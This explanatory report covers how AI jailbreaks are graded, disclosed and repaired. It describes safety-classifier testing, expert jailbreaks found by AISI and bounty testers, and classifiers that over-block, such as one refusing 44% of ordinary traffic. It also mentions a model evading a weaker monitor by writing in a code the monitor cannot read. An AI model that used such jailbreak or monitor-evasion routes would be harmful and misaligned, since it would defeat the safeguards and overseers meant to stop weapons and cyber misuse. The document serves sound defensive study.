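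A company can often suspend only some uses of a model. If a tenth of Fable's value came from cybersecurity, blocking every request in that field would cost $2 million a day and, on these figures, would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above 0.5%. Everyone else could carry on working. This works only if a crude temporary filter can recognise cybersecurity requests even when someone uses the technique that got past the original filter.

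### Grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. After restoring Fable 5, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale developed with partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four factors and add up the results.

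- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if it gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. The score is lower if most of the results are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
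- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack. The skill in question is skill at prompting AI models, not at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets 0.

Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by the same amount. If one point on any factor tripled the risk, for example, a jailbreak that scored a point higher on two factors would be nine times as risky. But addition overstates the risk of a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing, because it would still earn points for being easy and widely known despite being harmless. Anthropic avoids this by assigning level 0 whenever the capability gain is zero.

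Graders can raise the total but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a critical new flaw in software that millions of people use, if the company could not quickly block the technique, or if attackers could combine it with other known holes.

According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would be rated level 0, even though its discovery led to a worldwide suspension. That rating depends entirely on the first factor, which Anthropic measured itself. Anthropic also designed the scale after the dispute, when it had an obvious interest in a method that treated such findings as minor.

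### When the baseline moves

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how the same jailbreak can get different scores at different times. The flaw was in widely used logging software and let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. But the gain is measured against what other tools can already do, so a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today adds nothing, because the flaw is well known and security scanners detect it.

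A fixed baseline would soon become impractical because companies would have to keep blocking things anyone could do with free tools, and the false alarms would continue long after the blocking stopped helping. In a report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum likewise expects that some of today's advanced capabilities may become ordinary defensive practice.

But a baseline can move for a good reason or a bad one. Log4Shell became less dangerous largely because defenders learned to find and repair it. If a jailbreak that gives help with a weapon scores zero because three other models now give the same help, nobody is safer, and attackers have more places to get that help. The scale gives a zero in both cases. That zero correctly measures how much this particular jailbreak adds, but it is a poor guide to the overall danger.

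This can let safety decline gradually without anyone reporting a serious failure. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 100 hours, and each new model, once jailbroken, cuts that time by 10% compared with the best tools already available. After ten models, the attack takes about 35 hours. Each jailbreak might have scored low because it added little, although together they made the attack almost three times as fast.

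Graders could guard against this by scoring each jailbreak twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date. Companies could use the first score to decide how urgently to repair a hole, and governments could use the second to see how much the overall danger had grown.

The definition of "available" needs care too. If a rival model gives dangerous help only after someone jailbreaks it, counting that help as part of the baseline lets one company's weak safeguards excuse another's. FAR.AI responded to the same problem by publishing a minimum standard for all companies. It said in its announcement that a safeguard at one company isn't enough if the same request succeeds at another. A shared standard can work alongside comparison with a baseline, since a hole may be a low priority for one company to fix alone but urgent for the industry to fix.

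Scores can also become too low over time. If the three rival models in the weapon example got better safeguards, the fourth model's jailbreak would become much more useful to attackers. Someone would have to notice the change and grade the jailbreak again.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The industry had known about the problem since at least June 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the "baselining challenge" as an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. In November 2026 the Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. The framework's four factors, as Kumari summarises them in *Explained*, closely resemble Anthropic's.

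| Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond existing tools? | Capability gain: what new or restricted capability does it unlock? |
| Breadth: how many different tasks does it work for? | Capability scope: how broad or powerful is that capability? |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort does an attack take? | Ease of deployment: how easily can someone use it in practice? |
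| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain it? | Ease of discovery: how easily can others find and reproduce it? |

The clearest difference is in the second row. A jailbreak that unlocked one very powerful ability could score well on the Forum's version because of that ability's power. On Anthropic's version it would score poorly for breadth, and graders would have to use their discretion to raise the total.

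Kumari also reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, not by the technique alone. The same jailbreak may produce only an offensive paragraph from a simple chatbot, but expose customer records if the model is connected to a company's database. A single score for a technique can't reflect this difference, so each company that uses a model would still have to consider what the model can access.

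The Forum plans to test its framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. A shared scale would stop each company from choosing the definition that suits it best, but a company could still score its own failures leniently.

### Companies that mark their own work

Capability gain is probably the easiest factor to skew, because whoever grades it chooses which other models to compare and how hard to try with them. A company that wants a low score has a reason to try hard to get the same answer from a weaker model, while an outsider who wants a reward or publicity has a reason not to.

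At present, companies decide how to respond when someone reports a hole. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers, finds that they listen to its reports but dispute how severe the problems are. The developers also set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

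Anthropic has taken or promised some steps that would help. It opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it would set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to share new safeguards so that officials could test them independently, and to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, though Anthropic would still decide which ones were significant.

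Governments could do the grading instead, but they may not disclose their methods. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed a framework for judging the cyber risks of new models with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. The columnist compares this unfavourably with drug approval and car safety tests, whose methods are public. He suspects the government has little to hide yet because the science is immature. Some secrecy about attacks is reasonable, but companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

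It would be fairer if the company and the person who found the hole scored it separately, and an independent tester repeated the comparison with other models when the two disagreed. Publishing all the scores and the reasons for them would also let readers see whether a company always graded its own holes lower than outsiders did.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Security teams have graded software flaws for two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's framework as "CVSS-style". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, urges practitioners to pay close attention to Anthropic's proposal and to learn from the history of CVSS and two later systems.

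A well-known problem with CVSS is that people use its basic score to decide which flaws to fix first, though it measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, not how likely that is. Criminals never exploit most flaws, including many with very high scores. A team that works down the list from 10 may spend a week on a flaw that nobody uses while criminals break in through one rated 6. Different experts can also give the same flaw different scores, and the number alone doesn't show the reasons for the score.

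The first of the later systems, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The jailbreak scales partly capture this likelihood by including how easy a technique is to find and use, but none of the four factors directly records whether attackers are already using it. Anthropic does mention active use as one sign of the most severe jailbreaks. It promises to start putting temporary protections in place for these as soon as it confirms their severity.

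The other system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the number with a series of questions that lead to an action. This may suit jailbreaks better, because the important disagreement in June was about what to do. Governments already handle software flaws this way to some extent. In the same month as the Fable order, according to Satter, the US cyber defence agency CISA shortened the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days. It didn't order everyone to stop using the software.

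A similar set of questions for jailbreaks might look like this:

1. Does the technique give attackers more than they could get from other tools? If not, repair it in a routine update, or leave it open if the repair would cause too many false alarms.
2. If it does, can the company block it within a few days? If so, set a deadline, and make it shorter if attackers are already using the technique.
3. If the company can't block it quickly, can it switch off only the abilities that the technique exposes? If so, do that until the repair is ready.
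4. If not, suspend the model when the expected harm is greater than the value that users would lose.

If Anthropic's evidence is right, a review of Amazon's finding would have ended at the first question. Officials could have checked that evidence by having CAISI run the same comparison on other models. If that took a few days, they could have asked Anthropic to block only Fable's cybersecurity functions in the meantime.

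## Do safeguards get better over time?

When Anthropic repaired Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard in June 2026, it closed one known hole but added some false alarms. Developers make repairs like this all the time, and safeguards improve only if the gains accumulate. The best safeguards have become much cheaper to run, and the strongest protections against biological weapons are probably harder to break than they were in 2024, though expert testers still get past them.

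### The repair cycle

Testers hired by the hypothetical chemistry company found a reliable jailbreak after 31 hours, and the company decided to fix the weakness. Fixing a weakness like this takes six steps.

1. Someone finds a failure, in this case the outside testers.
2. The company confirms and grades it. Engineers repeat the attack to see how reliably it works, check whether the answers would really help a poisoner, and look for the cause.
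3. They generate examples, perhaps several thousand variations on the jailbreak. They add harmless questions that look similar, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything written in that style.
4. They retrain the classifier on the old and new examples together.
5. They retest it on the new jailbreak, on old attacks and on harmless questions.
6. They watch it in real use. The new classifier can first run silently beside the old one, recording what it would have blocked.

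The second step matters because the classifier isn't always at fault. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report of what at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let people keep receiving text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it, so retraining the classifier would not have helped.

The fifth step can send a company back to the third. Suppose the chemistry company gets these results.

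| Test | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on the new jailbreak that succeed | 95% | 3% |
| Successes among the 300 older attacks | 0 | 2 |
| Teachers' questions blocked | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The new classifier stops nearly all the variations, but it has two weaknesses that the old one didn't have, and it blocks more than 1% of teachers' questions, which is over the company's limit. A company that ran only the first test would miss these failures and think it had solved the problem.

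### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed one family of safeguards partly to make this cycle quicker. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind, software translates, rewords and disguises them, and the researchers train classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger or stop blocking a harmless topic, they can change the list and generate new examples.

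Here are the figures that Anthropic gave for each version.

| Version | Result of attacks | Human testing | Refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, January 2025 | No universal jailbreak | Over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Improved version, January 2025 | Under 5% succeed, down from 86% | None; automated test | 0.38 percentage points more | 23.7% |
| Successor, January 2026 | One serious hole in 198,000 attempts | 1,736 hours | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |
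| Fable 5 biology update, August 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 85% fewer biology blocks | Not given |

The two versions from January 2025 are easy to confuse because Sharma and colleagues describe both in one paper. About 183 people actively tried to make the prototype answer ten questions about weapons. None of their jailbreaks got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. The improved version was usable, but it covered only chemical weapons, and its result comes from an automated test. Neither version had both thousands of hours of human testing and a low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the failures they report, found one universal jailbreak in the first generation.

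*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more vulnerabilities in the 2025 design, which existed partly because one of its two classifiers checked the model's answers without the questions. The new classifiers check both together. In the final version, a probe that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more.

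They also rebuilt the 2025 design and measured four systems roughly the same way. A "serious hole" here is an attack that gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious holes | Attempts | Holes per million attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
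| Reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing is the clearest improvement. It is consistent with the earlier figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is a little under 1%.

In the like-for-like table, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, though the final version refuses more than the one before it. The apparent fall of almost 90%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is based on about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifier flagged over a month.

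It is also less certain that the final version is stronger than its predecessors, because the comparison depends on a single serious hole. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious holes in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, since the three systems together had eight serious holes in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate.

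The testing conditions also changed. Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top prize to $35,000. The extra help and bigger prize should make a safeguard look weaker. But the researchers also stopped counting attempts against a fixed allowance, which may have encouraged careless attempts and so lowered the number of holes per attempt.

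Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the third system, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

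### The biology update to Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that making the classifier more precise before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Starting strict makes sense when missing a dangerous question could be catastrophic and a false alarm only sends the user to a weaker model.

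Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now get through far more often. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists benefit little from the change.

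The 85% fall in blocks is a real benefit to users, but it doesn't show whether the classifier got better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose it used to block 1,000 biology requests an hour, of which 20 were dangerous, and now blocks 150. If the 150 include all 20, the update lets through no more dangerous requests than before. If they include only 15, five more get through every hour. The fall in blocks is 85% in both cases. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at subtle distinctions, but showing this would require miss rates from before and after the update.

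A company can also reduce its false alarms by changing its rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets people use the model to find software flaws. Blocking such a request was correct under the old rules. The new rules may well be better, but part of the drop comes from the policy change rather than a more accurate classifier.

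### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested safeguards from several companies, so its results don't depend on one developer's account. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past the later model's.

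The improvement is about fortyfold, but part of it depends on which jailbreaks were already public. The expert broke the first model with a jailbreak that anyone could have looked up, but had to invent a new one for the second. If someone had published that new jailbreak a week earlier, the expert might have broken the second model in minutes too.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to then, and it found much less progress in some places than in others:

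- Some recent models still fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks.
- Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much weaker than those against biological misuse, even on the same model.
- Models that anyone can download improved little. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes these models refuse, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public contest, a model's capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concludes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work a company puts into it. If so, safeguards won't improve automatically as models become more capable.

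More recent results are mixed. AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is slightly less than the seven it took to find one for biology in 2025, but jailbreaks outside biology used to be much easier to find, so it might still be an improvement for cybersecurity.

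According to the security site Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI later ran 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because OpenAI made repairs between the tests and AISI's testers could adapt their attacks.

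The same model did less well on a simpler test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly, so OpenAI may have accepted missing more high-risk prompts to avoid refusing safe ones.

### How failures reach developers

Developers find some failures themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of chip time. Hired testers, bounty programme participants and people with no ties to the developer report other failures.

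A bounty is a cheap way to get a lot of testing. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid $95,000 for 4,720 hours of work, by Sharma and colleagues' estimate, or about $20 an hour. That rate probably attracts few of the people a criminal group or a government could hire. A bounty's rules also affect what testers look for. In 2025, testers earned a prize once their answers were half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and many of the best entries scored well by exploiting the marking scheme rather than defeating the classifiers. In the later rounds, Anthropic paid extra for more detailed answers and less for jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions.

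Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the whole disclosure system is broken. Researchers have to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement before they can report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has signed may warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

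Jailbreaks are harder to report to other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude them from any disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer not to acknowledge reports because a record of known dangers could be used against them in court.

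Companies have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they fix it, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. That doesn't justify keeping it secret permanently. In computer security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months while the company fixed it, and then published. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works similarly. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. People who report a jailbreak can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic.

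Publishing repaired flaws, as is done in software security, would carry more risk for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. A software repair often removes the flaw completely, but a retrained classifier may still miss close variations on the jailbreak, and a published description could help people find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly allow for this by proposing that researchers describe their work only in general terms and keep the prompts and harmful answers private.

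They also want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, warn all the affected companies at once, and publish how often jailbreaks are found and how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre, but AI developers don't have to respond to these reports.

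### Why progress can stall or reverse

A fix may block only the attack that was reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, which would make each report much more useful. But AISI expected testers to find more attacks like those OpenAI had blocked in GPT-5.6, which suggests that this doesn't always happen.

Progress can stall even when every repair works. Suppose a safeguard has 200 holes. Each month the company finds and closes 20% of those that remain, while changes to the model open ten new ones. The total falls to about 60 within a year but never goes below 50, because at that point the company closes ten holes a month and ten new ones open. To get down to 25, the company would have to close 40% of the holes each month or open only five. In practice, progress would probably slow down sooner, since the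 holes that are easiest to find would be closed first.

A new model can create gaps in a safeguard that hasn't changed. AISI gives the example of a capable model conversing in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Existing gaps also become more dangerous when the model is more capable.

Attackers improve as well. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this could reduce the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. A fall from seven hours to one would then reflect better attacks, but the model's users would still be less protected.

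False alarms can also build up, because each repair may block a few more harmless requests. If 30 repairs each added 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate of the final version of Anthropic's classifier, the rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.35%, though nobody would notice any single increase. To avoid this, a company needs to revise the rules occasionally, as Anthropic did for biology, as well as make individual repairs. It may also need to remove old repairs for attacks that no longer work on the current model.

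### Real improvement or a stale test?

A classifier can score well on fixed tests by resisting familiar attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on automated tests can produce classifiers that fit too closely to a limited set of cases. Sharma and colleagues had guarded against this by testing on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises missing from the training data. But such a set stops being an independent test once developers use its results to choose between versions.

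Trying fresh attacks on both the old and the new version would reveal the difference. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Old version | New version, if it is really better | New version, if the test is stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacks | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Fresh attacks | 20% | 4% | 19% |

Last year's attacks give the same result in both cases. Testers also have to run the fresh attacks on the old version, because without its 20% result they couldn't tell whether the new version's 19% was an improvement.

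Human testing needs the same kind of comparison. Cunningham and colleagues tested their systems in separate campaigns, so some of the difference in results may come from who took part. A developer could instead keep the old version running privately and randomly assign testers to one version or the other, with the same questions, prizes and tools. Engineers could easily compare old and new versions of TCAS by running both through the same simulated encounters.

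If such a trial counted only serious holes, testers would need roughly 2.5 million attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the 2025 design's rate had halved. It would be more practical to count smaller successes too, such as each weapons question that someone gets answered.

To compare false alarms, the developer should run both versions on the same harmless requests and judge the results by the same written rules. After an update like the one to Fable's biology safeguards, experts could also read a random sample of the requests that the old version would have blocked and the new one allows. If they found no dangerous requests among 3,000, the rule of three would imply that fewer than about one in 1,000 newly allowed requests are dangerous.

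Developers could also publish how long they took to block each jailbreak, and whether it or a close variation worked again three months later. If most blocked jailbreaks work again in a slightly different form, the developer is blocking individual jailbreaks without fixing the underlying weakness.

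## How good must a safeguard be before people rely on it?

If a safeguard keeps improving, people can rely on today's version or wait for a better one, and either choice can lead to deaths. Researchers have studied this problem closely for driverless cars, which replace human drivers who are also far from perfect.

### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND, models road deaths under three rules. The first lets companies sell driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other two make companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

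RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that Kalra and Groves compared 500 scenarios because nobody knew when the cars would arrive, how quickly people would adopt them or how fast they would improve. Over about 15 years, the 10% rule saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best and more than half a million extra deaths at worst.

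The model assumes that driverless cars improve faster once they are on the road. An invented example shows how much this assumption matters. A country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars will do half the driving as soon as the law allows them. Today they are 10% safer than human drivers, and they will improve steadily until they are 90% safer.

| Rule | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
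| Release now, and road experience makes the cars 90% safer in 10 years | 11,500 |
| Release now, but the cars take 20 years to become 90% safer | 9,500 |
| Wait 20 years for cars that are 90% safer | 4,500 |

Learning on the road saves 2,000 lives here, but early release saves 5,000 even without that learning, because people use a safer car sooner. If a public backlash after an early crash led to a ban, the ban would have to last about 20 years before early release did worse than waiting.

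The comparison with an average driver is a more serious weakness. Suppose drunk drivers cover 5% of the miles but cause 30% of the deaths. Sober drivers are then 26% safer than average, so a car that is only 10% safer than average is about 22% more dangerous than a sober driver. If the cars replaced only sober drivers, deaths would rise. A rule that allows release at a small advantage therefore needs to specify whose driving the car will replace.

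### Waymo's record

The debate can now draw on crash data as well as models. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crashes alongside an estimate for human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas with nobody at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
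|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |

Most of the counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard formula for rare events, with the human figures taken as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

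Waymo calculates crash rates for human drivers from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adds unreported injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo (2026) calls the resulting data "unequivocal" and says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes.

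That total depends heavily on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo would have avoided about 513 of them, a reduction of 74%. The correction affects the total much more than chance, which could move it only between about 810 and 870. But Waymo's advantage doesn't depend on the correction, because the figures for airbags and serious injuries don't use it and are just as favourable.

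The human baseline also explains most of the difference between cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49.

### What the critics doubt

An outside check broadly supports Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. It also varied by city. The reduction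 was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, though Waymo had driven relatively little there.

This partly answers a complaint that even Waymo's defenders accepted. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded that the analysis would be more credible if it came from someone outside the company. Outsiders still can't check Waymo's competitors in the same way, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage, researchers can compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports, but not how often crashes happen. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common yardstick for companies' safety claims.

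Waymo's record is too short to settle whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the engineer Philip Koopman says that settling it would take a billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough data. The article gives 36,640 American road deaths last year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. By a rough calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely show that Waymo's death rate was below the human one. Human drivers would have about 11 deaths over a billion miles, which is enough to detect a large reduction.

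Some critics want a stricter benchmark than the average driver. A New York group called Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and other hired cars, but more that are serious. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. Waymo's cars have had so few serious crashes that the comparison depends heavily on what each side counts as serious. Waymo says there is no public data on professional drivers that would allow a proper comparison.

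However, Waymo has worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the stricter baseline hardly changed the result. A car that has 82% fewer injury crashes than average would also have far fewer than the sober drivers in the earlier example.

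Koopman also objects that most of the miles come from places with good weather. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after a flood swept away one of its cars. Snow or a widespread network failure might cause problems that don't appear in the record. Thousands of cars running the same software could also make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of human drivers are unlikely to do.

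Cheap driverless taxis might also lead people to travel more. Waymo says it would have to increase total driving by over 80% before crashes rose, but that figure is too low. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, each human-driven mile they replace removes 82% of that mile's risk, and each extra mile adds 18% of the risk of a human-driven mile. Injury crashes would rise only if the cars drove more than four and a half extra miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

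The evidence is therefore good enough to rely on these cars in the conditions where they have driven, but it doesn't yet justify the same confidence in a snowstorm. The argument for early release applies only partly to AI. A driverless taxi replaces a driver who would also have had crashes, but a new AI model may add a danger that didn't exist before. In that case, having a filter that is better than none isn't enough to justify releasing the model. The closest parallel to the car is a new model that replaces one that is equally capable but has weaker safeguards.

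### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that the person responsible may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the chemistry company could add a second classifier that costs $200,000 a year and prevents $100,000 of expected harm. By the earlier net-benefit formula, the company shouldn't buy it. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, ALARP requires the company to buy it unless the price is above $300,000. A strict filter with many false alarms can fail the same test, because the answers it wrongly blocks also count against it.

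The rule also has an upper limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between these limits. A company whose risk is above the upper limit has to find a better safeguard or stop the activity, even if it has already done everything practicable.

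ALARP therefore combines an absolute limit on risk with a requirement to reduce risk as far as is feasible. A company can't exceed the limit just because reducing the risk would be expensive, and it can't stop improving as soon as it gets below the limit.

A fixed limit can give odd results when the existing risk is high. An American's average chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 9,300 a year, which is above the British limit for the public. Regulators who applied that limit only to new technology might forbid a driverless car that was slightly safer than the drivers it replaced. The limit makes more sense for activities that add a risk than for those that replace one.

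Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and that ALARP eases this problem. ALARP alone probably can't, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no safeguard could ever be disproportionately expensive. A limit on the probability of catastrophe avoids this problem because nobody has to multiply that probability by the size of the harm.

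But a limit for individuals ignores whether people die separately or together. If everyone on Earth faces a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, that could mean about 800,000 separate deaths each year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everybody dies at once. The risk to each person is the same in both cases, but the second would leave nobody to recover or learn from it. The Health and Safety Executive partly allows for this with a separate guideline that a single accident killing 50 or more people should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year.

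### A safety case for an AI model

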